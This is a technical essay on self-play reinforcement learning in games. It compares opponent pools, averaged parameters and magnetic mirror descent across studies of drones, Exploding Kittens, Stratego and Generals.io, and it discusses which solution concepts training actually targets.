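In the badminton study, every run began with 3 million training steps against recent versions of the agent. One branch then continued the same way, while the other drew 70% of its opponents from older versions, favoring the more recent of these, and the rest from the newest versions and scripted players. Ding rated both branches through games against a shared set of saved versions. The ratings leveled off at around 3 million steps with recent opponents only, but kept rising until 5 or 6 million with the broader mix.

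This is the best-replicated of the three results, with five runs per method, though individual runs varied. The broader mix also doubled the share of scripted opponents from 5% to 10%, so older versions may not explain all of the improvement. The ratings also favored whichever branch had trained more against saved versions, because they came from games against such opponents.

### Forgetting in a chase between drones

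Tang and colleagues measured forgetting more directly. Under plain self-play, their pursuer and evader drones always trained against each other's newest version. They saved the evader after 10,000 training updates and tested pursuers from different points in training against it, scoring each one by the share of time it had the evader in view and within three meters.

| Pursuer | First run | Second run |
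|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 updates | 73% | 71% |
| After 20,000 updates | 55% | 46% |
| After about 30,000 updates | 54% | 43% |

The 10,000-update pursuer had an advantage in this test because it had trained alongside that evader. The drop still shows that later pursuers had lost much of their skill against an opponent that earlier ones could handle. In the training games, however, the pursuers seemed to improve. The final pursuers kept the newest evader in view 91% and 79% of the time in the two runs, up from 16% at the start.

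Part of that apparent progress came from the evader getting worse. Against a simple scripted pursuer that never changed, the evader was in view 9.5% of the time at the start of self-play and 4% after 2,000 updates. By the end of training, after 30,000 updates, it was in view 12.3% of the time, more than before self-play began. Both drones had adapted to each other at the expense of other skills. The paper doesn't report whether either drone returned to strategies it had dropped, so the results are evidence of forgetting but don't show whether training also cycled.

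Training against past versions helped the evader avoid the scripted pursuer. After the same amount of training, evaders that had faced all past pursuers equally were in view 6.1% of the time, compared with 5.3% for those that had more often faced the pursuers that beat them. The three kinds of pursuer performed similarly against the scripted evader, keeping it in view between 83% and 87% of the time.

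When Tang and colleagues matched all the learned pursuers and evaders against one another, plain self-play still had the best average in both roles. In DeepMind's short StarCraft runs, plain self-play had also outscored training only against past versions.

The drone averages depend on which groups are included, however. Self-play pursuers did best against self-play evaders, while pursuers that had focused on their hardest past opponents did best against the other two groups of evaders. With two runs per method, small differences between the methods could easily be due to chance.

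### Strength inside and outside the pool

Past versions of a program all come from the same training, so practice against them may not prepare it for other opponents. Ananda Kumar tested whether fixed opponents help in the card game Exploding Kittens. Players take turns drawing cards, and whoever draws the Exploding Kitten without a card to defuse it loses. Neither player sees the other's hand.

The pool began with 30 fixed opponents, including a random player, a rule-based bot and programs trained with five different learning methods. A copy of the learner joined every 10,000 games, so the copies far outnumbered the fixed opponents by the end of the 1.25 million games. The standard recipe drew opponents from the whole pool and favored even matches. A second recipe, called A-plus, differed only in restricting at least 40% of its choices to the fixed opponents. Near the end of training, A-plus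 still played almost 60% of its games against them.

| | Standard recipe | A-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against two language models | 85.2% | 92.7% |
| Win rate against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Win rate against the rule-based bot | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Average place among the 20 best trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

A-plus did better against every outside opponent and worse against other trained agents. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays copies of itself learns to beat strong players that play alike, while one that keeps facing different opponents learns to handle unfamiliar play. Across all 20 agents, a high place in the tournament didn't predict good results against the language models.

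Several details weaken this explanation. The random player and the rule-based bot were in A-plus's training pool, so only the language models were new to it. The language models were also weak. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. A-plus may therefore have learned to punish weak play rather than to cope with unfamiliar play, since many of its extra training games were against weak opponents. Distinguishing these explanations would require a strong opponent from outside the training pool.

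The harm from fixed opponents was also smaller than the average place of 17.7 out of 20 suggests. The standard recipe averaged only 14th, so the changed setting accounts for fewer than four places. The best-placed agents came from a recipe that used different teachers. All three A-plus agents in the tournament were saved versions from a single training run, as were the standard recipe's five, so the comparison covers only one run of each recipe.

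Even the ranking inside the pool depended on whether Ananda Kumar counted games won or opponents beaten. One agent from the standard recipe came second by games won but ninth by opponents beaten. It beat only eight of its 19 rivals, winning about 65% of its games against them, and it still won about 46% of its games against the eleven it lost to.

Some of the agents also beat each other in cycles, as in rock, paper, scissors. In an earlier tournament with 50 agents, 15% of the possible trios among the top 20 formed such a cycle. If every match were a coin toss, the figure would be 25%. Some of these cycles are surely due to chance, because winning 251 of 500 games was enough to count as beating an opponent. But in 26 of the 190 pairs among those 20 agents, the lower-rated agent won by more than chance would readily explain.

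## Stratego and Generals.io, top play without an opponent pool

Most of the remedies described so far change the learner's opponents, but another approach keeps plain self-play and changes how the network learns from its games. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players of the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io. These results are the strongest evidence that opponent pools and exploiters may be unnecessary, even in games with hidden information.

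### Turning a circle into an inward spiral

Self-play circles in rock-paper-scissors because each update moves the policy toward whatever beats it at the moment, and nothing pulls it back toward the even mixture. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, add such a pull. Their method, *magnetic mirror descent*, takes as its next policy the π that maximizes

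(average value of π's moves) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ)

The value q of a move is its average score against the current opponent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The second term penalizes distance from a fixed policy ρ, called the magnet, and α sets the size of the penalty. If the magnet gives every move equal probability, this penalty rewards randomness and is usually called an *entropy bonus*. The third term penalizes distance from the current policy πₜ, which limits how far one update can go. A smaller η means smaller steps.

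For a single decision, this has an exact solution. The new probability of each move a is proportional to

[πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη))

With an even magnet, the factor ρ(a)^(αη) is the same for every move and cancels out.

Suppose a policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and η is 1. Against a copy of this policy, rock scores 0 on average, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. Without a bonus, α is 0 and the update multiplies each probability by e^q, which gives 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195. Dividing by their sum gives 49.2%, 31.6% and 19.2%. With α = 1, the exponent is one half, so the update also takes the square roots of these numbers, giving 0.707, 0.567 and 0.441, or 41.2%, 33.0% and 25.7% after dividing by their sum. Taking square roots brings unequal numbers closer together. For example, a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes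 2 to 1.

The table continues both calculations. The percentages are for rock, paper and scissors.

| Updates | Policy without the bonus | Exploitability | Policy with the bonus | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0, 25.0, 25.0 | 0.25 | 50.0, 25.0, 25.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 49.2, 31.6, 19.2 | 0.30 | 41.2, 33.0, 25.7 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 42.5, 41.8, 15.7 | 0.27 | 35.8, 36.0, 28.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 31.8, 53.0, 15.2 | 0.21 | 33.3, 36.0, 30.7 | 0.03 |
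| 4 | 21.1, 60.7, 18.2 | 0.40 | 32.4, 35.1, 32.4 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 14.2, 10.3, 75.5 | 0.65 | 33.3, 33.2, 33.4 | 0.00 |
| 14 | 86.9, 6.5, 6.6 | 0.80 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.00 |

Without the bonus, the policy goes from mostly rock to mostly paper, then mostly scissors, and after 14 updates it is back to mostly rock, but farther from the even mixture than when it started. With the bonus, the policy cycles in the same direction but spirals inward.

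The bonus works only if the steps are small enough. Near the even mixture, an update with η = 1 and no bonus moves the policy about 15% farther from the mixture. A bonus with α = 1 then halves that distance, so the policy ends up 42% closer than it started. With a weaker bonus of α = 0.2, the policy still spirals inward when η is 1 but outward when η is 2.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the method converges in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite table of payoffs if η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff. Every update then shrinks a measure of the remaining distance by a factor of at least 1 + αη. The latest policy itself converges, unlike in fictitious play. The proof assumes that both players know the exact value of every move, which a neural network can only estimate. It covers games with many successive decisions only if each update treats a whole plan of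 play at once. Deep learning uses a version that updates each decision separately, for which Sokota and colleagues show convergence in experiments on small games.

### What the bonus costs

Training a policy with a bonus for randomness may make it play too randomly. The policy converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player maximizes the sum of its score and bonus, given the other's policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time at this equilibrium, just as they would at the equilibrium without the bonus.

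The drawback appears in the version of the game with a fourth move that beats the other three. The Nash equilibrium is always to play the fourth move, but with α = 1 the policy settles on playing it only 47.5% of the time, so an opponent who always plays it scores 0.525 on average. With α = 0.2, the policy plays the fourth move 98% of the time and has an exploitability of 0.02.

Designers therefore usually start with a large bonus and reduce it during training. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reducing it to zero lets magnetic mirror descent match the standard method for solving small games with hidden information. But *NashDreamer* (2026), a paper on a related method, notes that there is no known convergence result for a shrinking bonus. The theorem applies only to a procedure that stops short of the Nash equilibrium, so the support for the method used in practice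 is purely experimental.

### Seven thousand runs in small games

Magnetic mirror descent resembles ordinary *policy gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The most common, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), also limits each update, typically by no longer rewarding a change once an action's probability has risen or fallen by 10% or 20%. Most implementations can add an entropy bonus too. Because of these similarities, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that policy gradient methods had a bad reputation in games with hidden information only because researchers had used the wrong settings.

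To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability in five games. One is Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. The other four are variants of tic-tac-toe and of Hex on a three-by-three board, where neither player sees the other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations a player can tell apart, thousands of times as many as in the small poker game that most earlier papers used.

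The researchers compared seven methods. Three were policy gradient methods: PPO, a variant of it, and magnetic mirror descent. The other four were:

- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play.
- PSRO, a neural version of an older method called *double oracle*, which also trains against equilibrium mixtures.
- ESCHER, a neural version of *counterfactual regret minimization*, which records how much better each action would have done at every decision and shifts play toward the actions it regrets not taking.
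- R-NaD, the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program.

They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method in each game and ran each combination three times, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best combinations for each method and game ten more times with new random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

The policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four methods outperformed them. NFSP and R-NaD came close or matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was. In each of the four board games, at least half of the settings tried for PSRO had an exploitability of 0.98 or higher, where the maximum is 1. Magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in one tic-tac-toe variant and about 0.20 in one Hex variant, according to a separate check of the code.

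The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2 on average, while the defaults in popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. This fits the rock-paper-scissors calculation, where a weak bonus can't overcome the outward push of each update. The low defaults may also explain why policy gradients failed in earlier comparisons.

The older methods' guarantees still hold. One version of counterfactual regret minimization, run on full tables instead of neural networks, brought exploitability down to about 0.001 or less in all four board games within 512 rounds. Fictitious play on full tables was much slower, with exploitability still between 0.10 and 0.29 after 512 rounds in three of the four. For counterfactual regret minimization, at least, the difficulty comes from moving to neural networks. Its neural versions must either learn from very noisy estimates or, like ESCHER, explore by choosing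 moves uniformly at random, which makes it hard to reach enough of the important situations.

Rudolph and colleagues don't consider their hypothesis proven, because four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each older approach, and all the methods still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. They also say they expected policy gradients to win, and they published all the settings so that readers can check how they tuned the other methods. For AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the comparison is further limited because it included neither a league with exploiters nor ordinary self-play with a pool of checkpoints. It shows that policy gradients can do without a pool in the five games tested, but not that adding one wouldn't help.

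### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, bombs and soldiers of different ranks, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players see where the opponent's pieces stand but learn what a piece is only when it fights. A game can last hundreds of moves, and a player who always bluffs in the same situations becomes predictable.

DeepMind's program DeepNash, from 2022, learned the game through self-play without search or human games. Its method, R-NaD, also pulls the policy toward a reference policy, but by changing the rewards. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes a cycle of three steps:

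1. The system adds a penalty to the game for moving away from the reference policy.
2. It trains until play in this modified game settles down.
3. It makes the resulting policy the new reference and starts again.

Changing the reference avoids the lasting bias that a fixed magnet introduces. In the game with the unbeatable fourth move, a pull of strength 0.2 toward the even mixture leads to a policy that plays the fourth move 98% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, a pull of the same strength raises the figure to 99.99%. TStarBot-X's moving anchor used a similar idea.

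DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest Stratego bots and 84% of its games against human experts on the online platform Gravon, according to *Stratego Master*, a summary of the work. It ranked third on Gravon in April 2022. DeepMind (2022) says that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. In theory, exact updates converge to an equilibrium, but a Gravon ranking can't confirm that a neural network's play does.

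### Beating the Stratego champion

In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went well beyond this level with Ataraxos, a program they say cost a few thousand dollars. They trained a single policy with magnetic mirror descent. The final paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

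According to InternetUA's news report *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026), Ataraxos trained on 163 million games against itself, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash. The training updates started large and became smaller, partly to keep the program from cycling through the same strategies. Training took a week on 16 graphics processors. Another four processors spent four days training a second network, which estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, the program uses this network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces, then simulates how each candidate move would turn out.

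Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, over three weeks. It won 15, drew four and lost one. It also won 38 of 40 games against players who challenged it at the 2025 world championship.

The series against Niemeijer was a fairly demanding test of whether a person could exploit the program. According to the research team's match archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the program's strategy was fixed and Niemeijer knew this, so he could look for weaknesses and return to them in later games. Ataraxos did much better in this kind of test than ROA-Star had in StarCraft. But the series lasted only 20 games, far fewer than the adversaries that beat KataGo needed to find its weakness. Search during the matches may also have made up for gaps in the trained policy, so the result doesn't show how robust the policy is by itself.

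### Self-play in Generals.io

Generals.io requires a program to act in real time, which neither Stratego program had to do. Both players move at once, every half second, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player expands from a single cell, the *general*, which produces soldiers. A player sees only the cells next to its own territory, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and soldiers. Whoever captures the other's general wins.

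Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether choosing opponents is essential at this scale or whether a well-tuned learning rule is enough. The current network always played both sides, never a past version, and training used no human games. The reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They used PPO with an entropy bonus that fell from 0.05 to about 0.006. They left out magnetic mirror descent's penalty for moving away from the previous policy, since PPO already limits each update, and training remained stable.

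An untrained network moves at random and almost never finds a general at least 17 steps away, so it gets no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore began training with generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance in stages, each time the network won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

The team trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors, then put one fixed version on the game's public ladder for two months. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The results table includes some later games against the two strongest human players.

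| Opponent | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated 100 or higher | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |
| Human.exe, the best hand-written bot | 13 | 0 | 100% |

Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player ever, had 256 games to find a weakness in the program. Unlike AlphaStar, the program always used the same two accounts, and all its games were public. It won 12 of its 15 games against the top two players after the two months, which suggests that neither had found a reliable trick. No opponent who played it at least ten times during those months had a winning record against it.

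This is better evidence against an easy exploit than AlphaStar's 90 ladder games. But the matchmaking system chose the opponents, and players who want to win may not experiment with strange strategies. Straka and colleagues don't report measuring exploitability or trying to train an opponent specifically to beat the program. KataGo also had an excellent record against people before an opponent trained to beat it exposed its weakness in handling rings of stones.

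They also don't compare their method with the same training plus an opponent pool. The earlier program zero v3, which Straka and Schmid trained with human games, extra rewards and a population of three models, won one of 23 games against the new one, and that win came from a connection failure. Too much else changed between the two programs to attribute the new one's advantage to the lack of a population. The result shows that a pool isn't necessary for top play in Generals.io, but a pool might have made the program stronger or harder to exploit. The researchers tried three schedules for the entropy bonus and the learning rate, with similar results. They report no run without the bonus, so its role in preventing cycles is inferred from the theory.

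### A memory made of averaged parameters

The version on the ladder wasn't the latest network but a running average of the network's parameters over training. After each round of training, or *iteration*, the system updated the average as

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters

The averaged network didn't affect training. Straka and colleagues compared it with the latest network every 1,000 iterations in three large runs, playing 500 games each time. For the first few thousand iterations, the averaged network was weaker because it still contained much of the untrained network. From iteration 4,000 on, it was stronger in every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or an expected score of about 59%. By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or about 55%. Sokota and colleagues also averaged the parameters of Ataraxos.

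Straka and colleagues suggest that the average helps because it smooths out sudden changes from single updates and may retain behavior that works against opponents the current network no longer meets. The second effect would be a kind of memory that doesn't require an opponent pool.

The disc game shows how this could work. A circling player never reaches the unbeatable center, but the average of its positions over a full lap is the center. An average over a small part of a lap, however, stays near the edge. Neural networks also differ from the disc, because averaging the parameters of two good networks doesn't necessarily give a mixture of their strategies.

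The average also mostly reflects recent training. The last 1,000 iterations, which took a little over four hours in these runs, make up 63% of it, and everything more than 5,000 iterations old makes up less than 1%. If the network stopped using a defense on the second day of training, almost no trace of that defense would remain in the average by the seventh day. A pool could still contain an opponent from the second day that makes the defense necessary.

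The comparison can't distinguish between the two suggested reasons, because the average played only the latest network from the same run. A test of memory would match both against much older versions and compare their worst results, as DeepMind did when it measured forgetting in AlphaStar.

### Would it work in StarCraft?

DeepMind's short StarCraft runs give some reason for doubt. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from human play has much the same form as the pull toward a magnet, with the imitation network as the magnet. The penalty was part of the standard setup, so the plain self-play runs presumably included it, yet those agents forgot much more than agents that also trained against past versions. The pull may have been too weak, or the runs too short, since a policy spiraling inward can still lose to some of its older versions along the way.

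Exploration is a separate problem. An entropy bonus keeps an agent from dropping individual actions, which may be enough in Generals.io, where there is only one kind of soldier and a player can change plans by sending an army elsewhere. The bonus would do little to help an agent discover StarCraft's invisible Banshee attack, which AlphaStar could learn from human games. Starting the players closer together, as in Generals.io, would make early wins easier to find but wouldn't teach an agent to build Banshees.

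AlphaStar's league used about 600 times as many chip-days as the Generals.io program, although the chips aren't directly comparable. If regularized self-play worked in StarCraft, it could make the league's exploiters unnecessary. A fair test would give the single learner the computing power saved by removing them, then train a new opponent against the finished agent from each method to see which is easier to exploit.

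## What the training was aiming at

The main self-play systems all rewarded winning, but they trained against different opponents, and people have since found different weaknesses in them.

| System | Training opponents | Form of memory | Other pressures | Measure of success | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, self-play stage | A random earlier version | Pool of up to about 20 copies | Start from human games | Wins over its starting network and Pachi | No trained attacker reported |
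| AlphaGo Zero | Best version so far, on both sides | Last 500,000 games | Tree search, exploration noise | Ratings and matches against earlier programs | No trained attacker reported |
| AlphaZero | Newest version | Recent games | Tree search, exploration noise | Matches against leading programs | A replica lost 65% of its games to a trained opponent |
| KataGo | Itself | Recent games | Tree search; later, hand-written starting positions | Ratings among KataGo networks | Rings of stones, the gift attack |
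| OpenAI Five | Itself (80%), past versions (20%) | Pool of thousands of copies | Shaped reward, randomized games | Matches against professionals, public trial | Split-pushing |
| AlphaStar | Current main agents (35%), stored players (65%) | League of almost 900 players | Human data, randomness bonus | Rating on the public ladder | Photon Cannon rushes, all-flying armies |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Itself | Averaged parameters | Pull toward a magnet policy | Series against a world champion | None found in 20 games |
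| Generals.io program | Itself | Averaged parameters | Randomness bonus | Rank on the public ladder | None found on the ladder |

Of these programs, only KataGo has faced a long series of opponents that researchers trained to beat it. The other entries in the last column may be short mainly because nobody has looked as hard for ways to beat those programs.

### A score that can't rise

Let J(π; m) be the expected result of a policy π against opponents drawn from the distribution m, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Vinyals and colleagues similarly describe AlphaStar's learning rule as designed to maximize the win rate against a mixture of opponents. In plain self-play, the mixture contains only π itself.

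In a symmetric game, both players have the same options, and their scores add up to 1:

J(v; w) + J(w; v) = 1

If w is the same policy as v, the two terms are equal, so J(v; v) = ½, whether the policy is a beginner or a perfect player. (In Go, where Black moves first, this holds if each side plays both colors equally often.) Training therefore can't raise the current policy's score against itself.

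The Generals.io program trained with a randomness bonus and became the best player on its ladder, so its training must have been doing something other than maximizing J(π; π) plus the bonus. Because J(π; π) never changes, maximizing that sum would have increased only the bonus, and the program would have ended up moving completely at random.

An update can improve the score only against a fixed opponent. If a new version scores 0.52 against the old one, the score returns to 0.50 once both sides use the new version. The 0.52 therefore shows a gain only over the version that training has just replaced.

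Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that a fixed opponent is effectively part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem. Self-play keeps replacing that problem with a new one. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the opponent always throws rock, the learner's rewards for rock, paper and scissors are 0, +1 and −1. When the opponent switches to paper, those rewards become −1, 0 and +1.

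Whether solving a series of these problems leads to progress depends on the game. If the Elo formula describes the game exactly, the change that most improves a player against a copy of itself also raises its rating f fastest, so self-play increases f even though J(π; π) stays constant. In the disc game, there is no such rating for self-play to raise. Each small step around the circle reaches a position that beats the previous one, so the rating would have to rise all the way around and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

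When training mixes different kinds of opponents, the overall win rate is only partly informative. OpenAI Five played itself in 80% of its games, so its overall win rate was 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × J(π; pool), which can never exceed 60%. Under AlphaStar's prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), the win rate can even fall as the learner improves. For example, a learner that beats three stored opponents in 95%, 70% and 30% of games wins about 36% of its PFSP games under the (1 − x)² weighting. If its win rate against the middle opponent then rises from 70% to 95% and nothing else changes, the hardest opponent takes up 99% of those games and the learner's win rate across them drops to 31%.

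Biologists know a version of this problem as the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) explains that a steady score between two evolving populations may mean that neither is improving or that both are improving equally fast. A rising score may mean only that the other side has become worse, as partly happened with the pursuing drones.

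When DeepMind compared learning rules, it held the opponent distribution m fixed so that the win rates could be compared directly. AlphaStar's learner trained against ten fixed league exploiters, chosen with equal probability. Its average win rate rose from 49% to 82% as the researchers added two components to the learning rule.

Rho and colleagues instead tested their final policies against versions saved throughout training. Wins and draws together made up more than 50% of results against every version. This is useful evidence against forgetting, but it doesn't quite show that J was above ½, because a policy with 30% wins, 25% draws and 45% losses would pass the same test with a score of only 0.425.

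### Five candidate targets

The pools, AlphaStar's league, and the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo all change m but leave the reward for winning unchanged. Each choice of m suggests a different target. In the table, πₜ is the current version, held fixed during an update, and πᵢ is any stored version.

| Candidate target | Quantity to raise | Can training estimate it? |
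|---|---|---|
| Beat the current self | J(π; πₜ) | Yes |
| Beat the average past self | The average of J(π; πᵢ) | Yes |
| Beat every stored opponent | The lowest J(π; πᵢ) | Yes |
| Approach a Nash equilibrium | The lowest J(π; σ) over every possible opponent σ | No, except in small games |
| Beat humans | J(π; people) | Only by playing people |

A program's worst result against all possible opponents can't be better than its worst result against the stored ones, which can't be better than its average against them. It can therefore do well on average against the stored opponents but badly against one of them, or do well against all of them but badly against an opponent that isn't stored.

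AlphaZero trained only against its newest version, so its target can naturally be described as beating its current self. A learner with only that target should cycle through strategies wherever the game allows it. DeepMind's short StarCraft runs are consistent with this, since the plain self-play agents on average lost more than half their games against whichever earlier version of themselves was hardest to beat. It is harder to explain why AlphaZero also beat Stockfish, which it had never met in training, because it could have stayed ahead of its last version without being that strong. Something in the structure of chess, or in the tree search, must have turned many small wins over itself into general strength.

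AlphaGo's random choice of opponent from its pool comes closest to targeting the average past self. This target is flawed because it depends on how often engineers save copies. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors. Against an even mixture of the four, rock scores +0.25, scissors 0 and paper −0.25, so rock becomes the best reply although the game has no new strategy. The extra copy doesn't change any policy's worst result or the equilibrium, where the two copies share the one-third probability of scissors. Likewise, in a pool that grows at regular intervals, a style that lasts a month counts for about 30 times as much as one that lasts a day.

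In DeepMind's StarCraft runs, fictitious self-play was meant to keep agents able to beat past versions. It did, but it produced the weakest agents of the four methods, so this goal does little to explain how AlphaStar became strong.

AlphaStar's designers aimed for something closer to beating every stored opponent. The KataGo experiments show that this target is too easy. The last defender that Tseng and colleagues trained largely achieved it, since it could typically beat every adversary it had faced in training, but it was still vulnerable to a new one.

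A Nash equilibrium is usually the standard people want, because in a symmetric game an equilibrium strategy scores at least ½ on average against every possible opponent. KataGo lost nearly every game to the first ring attack, so its training had not approached an equilibrium by then. Ataraxos is a better candidate, because its learning rule provably converges to a near-equilibrium in small games with known payoffs, and Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half. But nobody has measured its exploitability in Stratego.

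Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that finding an equilibrium can be trivial. Suppose StarCraft had a button that forced a draw. A program that always pressed it would have zero exploitability but would score only 50% against a beginner. No team would have deployed such a program, so the teams must have wanted more than an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice. Equilibrium is therefore a reasonable proxy for winning in those games, though it is still a different goal.

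Berner and colleagues openly aimed to beat humans, the remaining candidate, although no people appeared in m. People did influence the training indirectly. For example, OpenAI's opponents played the latest version of Dota, so OpenAI had to keep up with new releases, and it switched to a new version eight days before the match against OG. DeepMind used human games partly to make AlphaStar robust against the kinds of play it was likely to meet online.

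Beating humans doesn't require either of these, as the Generals.io program showed without any human games. Beating humans is also a vaguer target than it sounds, because J(π; people) depends on who the opponents are and what they know. KataGo would beat practically every Go player who didn't know about rings, but it usually lost to Kellin Pelrine, who had studied them.

### One network instead of an average

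DeepMind's account suggests that AlphaStar's training aimed at an equilibrium. Vinyals and colleagues write that fictitious self-play avoids cycles because its mixture of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium, and they present the league as an extension of that idea. However, the convergence theorem applies to the mixture, not to the latest policy.

OpenAI deployed a single recent network, and DeepMind deployed one for each race. These networks are closer to the latest response than to the average of all responses. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest response stays fully exploitable however good the average becomes. Only AlphaStar's demonstration version, which used an equilibrium mixture of agents, came close to the theory.

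DeepMind could fairly reply that a neural network changes gradually and can choose its actions at random, whereas the latest response in fictitious play always throws a single move. The network may therefore behave more like an average of its recent past than the rock-paper-scissors example suggests. Consistent with this, the agents that combined self-play with PFSP won about 71% of their games against their most difficult ancestor. However, that figure comes from short runs, and the theorem neither predicts nor guarantees it.

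This objection is weaker against the max-min reading, in which AlphaStar's target was to do as well as possible against its toughest opponent. That reading concerns a single policy, which is what DeepMind deployed. If it is right, the main agents should have no very bad matchups inside the league. But in the copy of AlphaStar's league made by the Tencent team that built ROA-Star, the main agent won only 1% of its games against one player. That league had far less training than the original, so the result counts against the method's reliability more than against DeepMind's description of its aim.

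Both readings also depend on what the league contains. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that looks obsolete may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet. If a pool contains only rock and paper, rock looks obsolete until someone discovers scissors. DeepMind found that old players dropped out of the league's equilibrium. This shows that newer players beat them, but it doesn't rule out an undiscovered strategy that would bring some of them back.

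### Solution concepts

Researchers in competitive coevolution had been arguing about such targets for years before AlphaStar. They call a rule for deciding what counts as a solution a *solution concept*. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) lists the Nash equilibrium and two others:

- *Maximum expected utility*, which means the best average result against all opponents, if each is equally likely.
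- The *Pareto-optimal set*, which treats each opponent as a separate objective. A policy belongs to this set if no other policy does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

Maximum expected utility, Pareto optimality and equilibrium can select different policies from the same results. For example, one policy might beat three opponents in 95%, 70% and 30% of games, while a second beats them in 65%, 65% and 60%. Maximum expected utility favors the first policy, and the Pareto-optimal set contains both. In a game where one side picks a policy and the other picks the opponent, the equilibrium uses only the second policy, because the other side would answer the first with the opponent that beats it 70% of the time.

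In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) considered an algorithm that avoids forgetting by storing every strategy it discovers, and that regularly reports the best solution so far. Ficici showed that the reported solutions improve steadily only under some solution concepts, and that the concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

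Suppose a rock-paper-scissors algorithm has stored all three moves and always reports the one that beats its last report. It will cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, even though it has forgotten nothing. The algorithm follows its rule correctly, so if the designer wanted an equilibrium, the mistake was choosing a rule that implements a different solution concept.

On this view, a designer should choose the solution concept first and then build a memory that suits it. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) explains the motivation. An evaluation that changes along with the opponents saves the designer from having to define a fixed one, but it can be unstable. The Nash Memory, an archive that stores a mixture of strategies, guarantees steady progress toward an equilibrium in symmetric games, and the paper extends it to asymmetric ones.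 Another archive, MaxSolve, offers a similar guarantee for maximum expected utility.

According to *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution*, such guarantees hold only if the search keeps producing new strategies that are diverse enough. KataGo's self-play would not meet that condition, because the search would never find the ring attack and so an archive could not store it.

Simione and Nolfi chose maximum expected utility as their goal, partly because an equilibrium strategy doesn't necessarily perform well. They evolved 80 simulated predator robots and 80 simulated prey robots. In each phase, ten robots from one side evolved against ten selected opponents. They then tested the evolved robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80 from the old population and the newcomers combined. A robot that had improved against its ten opponents but become worse against the others would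 usually lose its place. They report that this produced long-term progress against opponents in general, which earlier experiments of this kind had not achieved.

AlphaStar's league stored copies of its main agents on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well they played. AlphaGo Zero tested its new versions, but only against the current best one.

Even an average over "all possible opponents" requires choosing m. Most possible policies play terribly, so weighting them equally would mostly reward beating terrible players. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier work on Othello in which players trained against randomly generated opponents did much worse than players trained against an archive. In their own experiments, they gave more weight to results against opponents that performed well on average. Their sample of 80 came from the same evolutionary run, so it might share blind spots, as KataGo's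 two sides did.

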